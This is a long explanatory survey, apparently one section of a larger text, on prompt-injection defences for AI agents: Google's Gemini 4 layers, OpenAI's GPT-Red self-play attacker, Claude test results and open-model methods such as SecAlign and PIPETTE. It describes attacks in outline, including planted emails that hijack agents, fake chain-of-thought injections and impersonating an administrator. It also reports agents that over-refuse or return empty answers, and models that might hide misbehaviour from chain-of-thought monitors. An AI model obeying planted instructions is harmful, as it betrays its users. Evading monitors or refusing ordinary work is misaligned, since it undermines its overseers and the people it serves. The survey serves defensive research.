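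Retraining is also too slow for an attack that is already in use. The team can instead change fixed rules, such as which web addresses Gemini may open or which tools it may use one after another. It can also block a specific pattern of text, which stops only the attacks that match the pattern but gives the team time to prepare a broader fix.

### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's summary states that Argon did significantly better than an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on all the prompt injection tests, and resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico.

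That is a very low rate, but it is comparable with the 18% or the 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 only if the tests used the same attacks and the same number of attempts. If 0.7% is the success rate of a single attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. If each case allowed an adaptive attacker hundreds of attempts, 0.7% would be far better than anything Google reported in 2025. An attacker can also send one injection to many people. At a 0.7% success rate, about 700 of every 100,000 agents that read a malicious email would obey it if no other defence blocked it. The 0.7% may also be an average, with much higher rates in a few scenarios.

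thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a detailed commentary on the safety report, calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class. The commentary also raises two concerns about the report's results in general. Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thezvi argues that it picks whichever makes Argon look better. Argon is also much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being tested, and the effect on its scores is unclear. For prompt injection, this could matter if Argon is more careful with a suspicious email when the inbox around it looks artificial.

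The report also says that Google monitors Argon's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors, because the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. *Sleeper Agents* had shown a similar danger with hidden triggers.

Outside tests give some idea of how hard the newest Gemini models are to attack. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark from real-world attacks, with long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes this benchmark as the only one known to include a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is right, a score of zero on the other benchmarks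 shows only that their attacks are too weak to reveal Carbon's weaknesses.

Motivated attackers with enough time have so far been more successful than the attacks in fixed benchmarks. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports on a public contest in which 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model. The contest took place before Argon's release. Because each model faced an average of about 21,000 attempts, the results show that determined groups can hijack an agent, but not that an ordinary attacker would do so quickly.

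### Defences outside the model

Google does not rely on the training alone. It explains Gemini's product defences with the example of an agent investigating a surprisingly high electricity bill. The agent reads old bills in the user's email, visits the electricity company's website and runs a program to compare the user's consumption with peak prices. Any of the emails or web pages could contain an injection.

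Separate classifiers scan this material before it reaches the part of Gemini that plans the work. The model then applies its own checks and should treat what it reads as information instead of instructions. If an injection gets past both, fixed rules limit which web addresses the agent can open or send data to. This makes it harder to leak private data through a specially written link.

Other defences restrict the agent's actions. It runs programs on an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. Policy Guardian inspects commands and file changes before they run. It uses fixed rules to approve routine ones and sends doubtful ones to a language model, which compares them with the user's request and the session history. The Action Safety Agent checks actions on websites and in connected apps. It asks the user to confirm any action with serious consequences, even if the user has told Gemini to always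 allow that tool. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it hands control of the browser to the user.

The fixed rules have an advantage against unseen attacks because they don't depend on recognising the attack. A rule that stops the agent from sending data to an unknown address works equally well whether the injection uses an old trick or a new one, whereas adversarial training works against a new trick only if the model responds to it correctly.

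Several layers can also make a successful attack much rarer. Suppose the classifiers miss 10% of injections, the model obeys 5% of those, and the link rules fail to stop 10% of the resulting leaks. If the failures are independent, one attack in 2,000 succeeds. But if an attacker finds an injection that reliably gets past both the classifiers and the model, only the link rules remain, and one attack in ten succeeds. The layers that use language models may also share weaknesses. For example, if Policy Guardian's model reads a session history that includes the planted text, the same injection might mislead it too.

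Rules about the agent's actions can't protect the answer it gives. An injection might make the agent blame the wrong appliance for the electricity bill or recommend a more expensive tariff, without opening a forbidden link, running a dangerous command or taking any action that needs confirmation. The user depends on the classifiers and Gemini's training to stop such attacks.

Before launch, Google's red-teamers tested the whole system by planting injections in shared documents, emails and web pages. They tried to make Gemini leak private data through the browser, skip its requests for confirmation, reveal its system instructions or misuse the isolated computer. Google turns the attacks they find into automated tests, which it reruns as its models and tools change. The tests can show whether an old weakness has returned, but Google still needs its red-teamers and outside researchers to find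 new ones.

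## OpenAI's automated attacker and the models trained against it

Google relies largely on people to find new attack techniques, and its software then generates variants of them. OpenAI has tried to automate that discovery as well, by training language models to attack its own agents. In December 2025, it announced that one of these attackers had found a new class of prompt injection that worked on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. In response, the company gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the attacker worked.

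### The find-and-retrain loop

The Atlas agent can click and type in a user's browser much as the user would, so a malicious email or web page could lead it to send messages or money. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the resignation letter instead.

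The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning on its own successes and failures. Before settling on an injection, it could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over outside attackers. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some of its attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

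When the attacker finds a new attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. OpenAI can also see from the records where monitoring or the agent's safety instructions could have stopped an attack. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process.

OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the Atlas update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the retraining helped. It compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so the loop is meant to find attacks before outsiders do and make them harder to carry out, which is close to Google DeepMind's stated aim for Gemini. OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks.

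### Training an attacker and its defenders together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. The researchers trained it from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, with about as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

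GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. One round works like this:

1. Pick a task, such as answering a question from web pages, and one of the defending models to carry it out.
2. Pick a place where the attacker may plant something and a goal for it, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address. Show the attacker limited information, usually the user's latest message and the original content at that place.
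3. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the defender and revise it. Only the final version counts.
4. Check that the final version respects the limits of the scenario. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. Plant the attack and let the defender carry on from there.
6. Score both models and update both by reinforcement learning.

The revision in the third step makes the attacker more efficient. In a separate test with an attacker that was not learning, revising one attack over several tries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent tries.

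When the attacker plants something in material that an agent reads, the rewards amount roughly to

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=V\,G,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-G)\,T$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the attack stays within the limits, $G$ is 1 if the defender does what the attacker wanted, and $T$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is otherwise 0. If an agent notices an injection in an inbox and stops without summarising the emails, $G$ and $T$ are both 0, and neither side gets any reward. The defender therefore can't do well by abandoning every suspicious task, nor can the attacker by merely causing disruption.

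The limits keep the attacker to what an outsider could plausibly do. It may change one tool result, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few files that the user doesn't control closely. It may not change the user's own instruction files or how the search tool works. Some scenarios also restrict the length or format of the attack. Ordinary programs and language models check these rules, because the attacker could otherwise earn rewards by editing parts of the task that no real attacker can reach. GPT-Red did have more information than an outsider would, though. It sometimes received a record of everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its words.

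Wallace and colleagues built most of the scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as web research, handling email and calendars, programming, and operating a computer from screenshots. In some scenarios, the attacker has to put its instructions inside an image, such as a receipt or an advertisement. As OpenAI adds tasks to make its agents more capable, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

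Another group of scenarios covers direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes the user's message and tries to override the developer's instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. A program can often judge whether an attack succeeded, but attackers learned to exploit the program. In one example, the developer banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though most people probably wouldn't. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. A defender trained on them may learn more about the scoring program than about attacks that could do harm.

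### How the attacker narrowed

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the team trained only the attacker and left the defender fixed, the attacker became better against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself. KataGo's attackers, which also faced fixed opponents, had narrowed in the same way. OpenAI used both remedies that Tseng and colleagues had proposed for Go: a varied population of opponents and a defender that keeps learning.

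A varied group of defenders helps because a trick that beats one of them may get no reward against another. To test whether the attacker was adapting to its opponents, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Some of the attacks failed on other defenders, so the attacker had learned to target particular weaknesses. This test doesn't show how many distinct techniques it could use. The team judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and did not measure technique coverage. Researchers have tested the effect of technique coverage separately on small open models.

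The best evidence for self-play itself comes from a smaller experiment with direct injections. The team trained a small defender from the GPT-5 series against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Training against the learning attacker produced the defender most robust to attacks held out of training, and did so fastest. It also used more compute because the team had to train two models, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives the most robustness for a given amount of compute.

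During that run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped as the defender learned to stop its latest strategy. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later. In one of these, which OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats it as a decision it has already made. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender, whereas in the Go experiments some later attackers had been weaker than earlier ones.

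### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models named, from largest to smallest, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. At least for one set of attacks, the team measured how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, because it would be useful to real attackers.

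OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker to train several older models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with its immediate predecessors therefore doesn't isolate the effect of this kind of training. GPT-5.1 had no such training, but it differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways.

The announcement gives three results for direct injections:

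- Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's figures imply a fall from 94.8% to 4.1%. The attacks in that test came from an attacker that had specialised in this technique.
- On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. The announcement gives neither failure rate, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.
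- Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, or one in 2,000.

An agent that reads other people's emails and web pages mainly faces indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct injections. The rates were lower for the two smaller models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

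OpenAI also reports that it tested for over-refusal and that the training did not affect the model's normal abilities, but it gives no figures for either. The reward for finishing the user's task should help limit over-refusal, since R2D2 had no comparable reward for answering an attacked request usefully and refused many harmless requests.

### New scenarios with the same attacker

The announcement reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, so the result measures GPT-Red's strength rather than GPT-5.6's robustness. OpenAI internally rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's public contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios or goals.

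Some of that gap comes from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better once it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red also worked outside the contest. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In ten tests of stealing data from a programming agent, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on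 the harder ones.

For a defender, a new scenario and a new attacker are different challenges. The table separates the two for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Scenarios | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | Held out, but of a familiar kind | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Strongest attacks and held-out datasets | Partly new, including all programming tasks | GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |
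| New attacks in the 2025 contest scenarios | New | GPT-Red | Under 4% |
| Old attacks from the 2025 contest | New | Human red-teamers | 0% |
| Attacks from the 2026 contests | Set by Gray Swan | Gray Swan's contests | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

The second row shows that GPT-5.6 is still vulnerable to GPT-Red's strongest attacks. Training raised its robustness on these held-out tests to between just over 50% and 89%, although the training included only weaker attacks and no injections in programming tasks. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors or tasks with no clear right answer. Even so, the 0.05% in the first row is far too low to be taken as a general failure rate.

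The third row is a good test of new scenarios, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test doesn't measure how well it would resist a different attacker.

### Attackers that took no part in training

Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, and none worked. This is a static test, since people wrote those attacks for older models.

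OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes another test with known injections. On attacks through connected apps such as email, resistance rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Sol. On stronger attacks through search and other tools, resistance rose from 42.3% to 56.8% and then 91.0%. Sol's resistance to jailbreaks over several turns was comparable to that of recent models. GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks and long conversations, so the gains may not extend far beyond the attacks it was trained on most.

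The speed setting may also affect how well a model resists injections. The paper's tests used a high level of reasoning, but many people use ChatGPT at its fastest setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the versions made for ChatGPT, tested at their lowest level of reasoning, resisted injections about as well as earlier fast models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) provides the best comparison of a familiar attacker with outside ones. Astra, the successor to Sol, also trained against an automated attacker. In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold drop.

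The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. If attempts were independent, the outside results would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only about a 3.5-fold drop. Astra also had its safeguards switched on in the outside test, so the model's own improvement may have been smaller. The two tests used different scenarios, but the results fit the pattern from earlier cases that training helps most against the attacker it used.

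For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested this more directly. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and the attackers in its multi-turn tests were also new to Astra. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. OpenAI did not report a similar split for prompt injection.

### Anthropic's models and pasted text

Anthropic also trains its Claude models against prompt injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes reinforcement learning on simulated web content that rewards Claude for recognising and refusing malicious instructions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0%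 for Opus 5. That is lower than Astra's 8.5%, but the two tests may have used different attacks.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000. Willison thinks the labs' training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

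Training on injections in tool results could also fail to protect a model when the same text arrives in a user's message. If a user pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks for a summary, any instruction planted in the email becomes part of the user's own message, which the model has learned to obey. GPT-Red's indirect scenarios put attacks in tool results and files, and in its direct scenarios the person writing the message is the attacker. Neither clearly covers an honest user who pastes in someone else's text. Developers could test this by moving the same injections from tool results into users' messages and comparing the success rates.

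## Small open models: more attacks or more kinds of attack

Google and OpenAI keep their training attacks private, so outsiders can't change one part of the recipe and see what difference it makes. Researchers can do this with open models. Their experiments bear on whether developers extending a training set should add more attacks or more kinds of attack.

### Training on two simple injections

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on only two kinds of injection. In 90% of the examples, an unrelated instruction follows the text that the user wants processed. In the rest, a fake answer to the user's request comes before the new instruction, so that the task seems finished. A short program can build the whole training set by joining pieces from a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

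Each example has a good answer $y_w$, which responds to the user, and a bad one $y_l$, which responds to the planted instruction. An earlier method called StruQ trained models only towards the good answer. That works for a classifier with a few classes, where raising one probability lowers the others. But a language model can produce so many different texts that making one good answer likelier has little effect on the bad one. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model which of two answers to prefer:

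$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input with the injection, $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are probabilities under the model in training and the original model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the good answer's probability stays the same and the logarithm of the bad answer's probability falls by 20, the loss drops to 0.13. Training can therefore lower the loss just by making the bad answer less likely.

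Chen and colleagues tested the result with three attacks they had not used in training, all of which use optimisation to find injections. The strongest attack succeeded in 89% of cases on Mistral 7B and 97% on Llama 3 8B, two open chatbots. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign in this test, but it had only 208 short tasks, and every injection was an instruction to print the same phrase. On a benchmark with thousands of different injections, a hand-written attack succeeded in 6.5% of cases when it came at the end of the text, as in training, and in 11.0% when it came at the start.

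In SecAlign, a program writes every attack before training starts, and the attacks don't change as the model learns, so the method has no counterpart to the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula. Chen and colleagues considered optimising attacks during training but estimated that it would take thousands of GPU-hours even for their small dataset.

### An agent that did nothing

A year later, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tried the same recipe on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The model was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated tasks such as paying bills and sending messages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the agent lost most of its usefulness, with benign utility dropping from 59.8% to 6.2%.

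SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the input during training, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after the developer's instructions, so the model ignored it and returned an empty answer. An agent that does nothing can't obey an injection either, so the attack success rate alone made this failure look like perfect security.

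Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the text, and it uses the original model's own answers as training targets in place of answers from an outdated OpenAI model. Results with only one of the changes show that it needs both:

| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
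| Own answers, injections only at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Old answers, injections at both ends | 15.5% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% occurred only with this Llama model, which often failed to call its tools properly or got stuck in loops before the training. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered benign utility by one or two percentage points.

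Meta-SecAlign was much less effective against strong attacks. When GCG, the gradient-based token search, could adapt to the 70-billion-parameter models, it succeeded in 98.1% of cases without a defence, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences retested

Of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, three rely on training against attacks, and adaptive attacks broke all of them:

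- StruQ failed in every case they tried.
- Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search.
- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.

In every automated attack, a program proposed attack texts, ran them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write the next batch. In one version, the program was a language model trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a population of texts evolved over many generations. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models made the planted text look as if it came from a source more trusted than a document.

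Nasr and colleagues compare this failure to the early years of work on images, when networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks failed against better ones. They argue that training has given meaningful robustness only when the developer optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. Even this may not be enough, because in Go, KataGo's nine-round defender trained on freshly optimised attacks and still lost to variants of them.

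The retest does not show how much effort an attacker needs to break the defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Meta-SecAlign may still stop attackers who make only a few attempts.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that it had picked for being vulnerable.

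### When the larger training set did worse

If fixed templates are too weak, developers can instead train the model on attacks from a program that learns to break it. *PIPETTE* tests this with two such programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models that learn to write injections through reinforcement learning, earning a reward for each injection that works on an undefended target. The researchers ran both programs on 560 training tasks, kept every successful injection and trained the target separately on each program's injections.

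On Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked like the better source of injections. It broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. On Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith was only slightly ahead, breaking 27.32% of the tasks and supplying 1,783 injections, compared with 25.18% and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

The trained models were then tested against three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, and the other two were adaptive searches with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack.

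| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four settings, training on the larger collection of attacks, which came from the more successful attacker, produced the weaker defender. The exception was supervised training on Qwen3-4B.

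This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The test had 40 tasks, so each success changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The exception is a difference of one task, and the two Llama results differ by one and two tasks. Only the first row has a large gap, of 19 successes to 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the outcomes independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The comparison shows that breaking twice as many training tasks didn't reliably produce a better defender, but it is too small to show that a larger collection does harm.

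It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning with either collection helped Llama. Against the undefended model, one adaptive search succeeded in 17.5% of the same 40 tasks, and the fixed attack succeeded in 30.5% of a larger set. The highest attack success rates against the trained models, 25.0% and 27.5%, are not clearly lower.

In a related experiment from their other paper, He and colleagues added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to an existing training set, but the new attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Here the second model was trained on all of the first model's examples plus the new ones, so the additions are the most likely cause of the rise. Still, this is a single rise of five percentage points, reported by the same group of researchers.

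### Rewording a few techniques

*PIPETTE* proposes that the attackers kept reusing the same few techniques. An attacker rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second technique once the first one works. It can break more tasks by repeating that technique, which adds examples without teaching the defender anything new. OpenAI saw similar narrowing when it trained an early version of GPT-Red against a single defender.

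RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures meant to prevent this, but they deal with wording. RL-Hammer's optional diversity rewards, for instance, compare two injections by their words or overall similarity. Its developers found that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while using the same technique.

*PIPETTE* adapts Dabas and colleagues' dictionary of jailbreak skills to measure techniques instead of wording. Its version holds 32 basic techniques for diverting an agent, drawn from the attacker's successful injections. For each new injection, the program finds the few entries that best reproduce a description of how it works. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for the injection.

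The explainability score is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is strict. Suppose an injection has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary accounts for the minor component and one critical component. Critical components count double, so the dictionary covers three fifths of the total weight, which gives a rating of 2. A missing critical component lowers the rating by another point, so the final rating is 1 and the score is 0.

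The researchers built a dictionary from each attacker's injections after every 25 training steps and measured how well it explained the unseen fixed attack. If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, this score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving or drifted down after about 50 steps, although its collection of injections kept growing. The score can fall even if the collection hasn't lost any techniques, because repeated techniques can crowd rarer ones out of a dictionary with only 32 entries.

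These scores fit the proposed explanation, but they depend on a language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human judgement. *PIPETTE* also acknowledges that low coverage may not be the only reason successful attackers made poor teachers.

### A reward for new techniques

*PIPETTE* then trains its own attacker with an extra reward for novelty:

$$r_{\text{new}}=S\,(1-E)$$

$S$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is its explainability score under the current dictionary. A successful injection earns nothing extra if the dictionary already explains it completely, and the full reward of 1 if the dictionary can't explain it at all. Failed injections earn nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing strange but useless text. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old records so that the attacker can't get the reward again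 by returning to an earlier technique.

With this reward, the attacker's dictionary explained the unseen attack much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Training on this attacker's injections gave the lowest worst-case attack success in all four settings. The rates for Qwen3-4B and Llama were 20.0% and 10.0% with reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5.0% with supervised training.

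This comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity, because the new attacker also broke the most training tasks and supplied the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, its advantage over PISmith was 27.5 points. That is hard to attribute to 16% more examples, since PISmith had supplied more examples than RL-Hammer and this had not helped there. Still, a more direct test would give two defenders the same number of injections, one set narrow and the other varied.

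### Losing the ability to do the job

Training on injections can also make an agent worse at ordinary work. The next table shows benign utility on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack.

| Model and training method | Before training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | *PIPETTE*'s attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
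| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

In every case, supervised training lowered utility more than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training teaches the agent to copy a recorded series of correct actions, but not what to do after departing from the recording. The agent may then learn to give up whenever a document contains something that looks like an instruction, even a harmless one.

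An agent that completes few tasks of any kind will also complete fewer of an attacker's, which lowers its attack success rate. When Llama was trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, supervised training seemed safer than reinforcement learning, with a worst-case attack success rate of 15.0% compared with 25.0%. But the supervised model completed only 15 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the reinforcement learning model completed 29 and the original model 39.

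The agent's utility fell even though reinforcement learning rewarded it only when it both finished the user's task and ignored the injection. OpenAI uses essentially the same rule for GPT-Red's defenders. Utility may have fallen because the agent gets one reward for a whole series of actions. Stopping too early and obeying the injection both score zero, so the reward doesn't directly show which step was wrong.

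*PIPETTE*'s own defence therefore also scores individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, and can compare how likely the agent would be to write each token under two opposite orders:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first order and 0.1 under the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token that is more likely under the second order gets a negative score. The agent also learns to check in writing, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves something the user asked for.

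On Qwen3-4B, the outcome reward alone reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token scores reduced it to 1.4% and raised benign utility from 59.8% to 65.0%, slightly above the original model's 61.9%. These utility figures correspond to 58, 63 and 60 completed tasks, so it is safest to conclude only that the full method avoided a loss of utility.

Evaluations also need to measure utility during an attack. PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious documents, reduced the same attack's success on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%, but the agent then finished only 16.2% of users' tasks, compared with 58.1% with *PIPETTE*. An agent can also finish the user's task and still carry out the injection. Under one adaptive search, Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, another trained defence, finished 92.5% of users' tasks but carried out the injection in 30% of cases, so it finished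 the task without carrying out the injection in at most 70% of runs. With *PIPETTE*, it finished 90% of tasks and carried out the injection in 5% of cases, so the equivalent figure was at least 85%.

### Results under adaptive attack

*PIPETTE* reports attack success rates between 0% and 10% for the complete method under the two adaptive searches. The table shows the results for the stronger search, a genetic search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues.

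| Model | Before the training | With an earlier trained defence | With *PIPETTE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not compared | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B's drop from 92.5% to 10.0% is the most impressive result, since OpenAI had already trained the model to give instructions in tool results the lowest priority. The test is less informative for Llama, because the search succeeded in only 17.5% of cases before any defence. That rate may have been low because a model that fails most ordinary tasks often fails at the attacker's tasks too.

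The searches were also fairly weak. The attacking model had 4 billion parameters, stopped after about 250 attempts and had no instructions specific to getting around *PIPETTE*. The same kind of search broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases in Nasr and colleagues' retest but in only 12.5% here. The two tests used different models and tasks, but a difference that large suggests that a stronger attacker would also do better against *PIPETTE*. However, a fixed attack had already broken Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so they were probably harder to defend than average.

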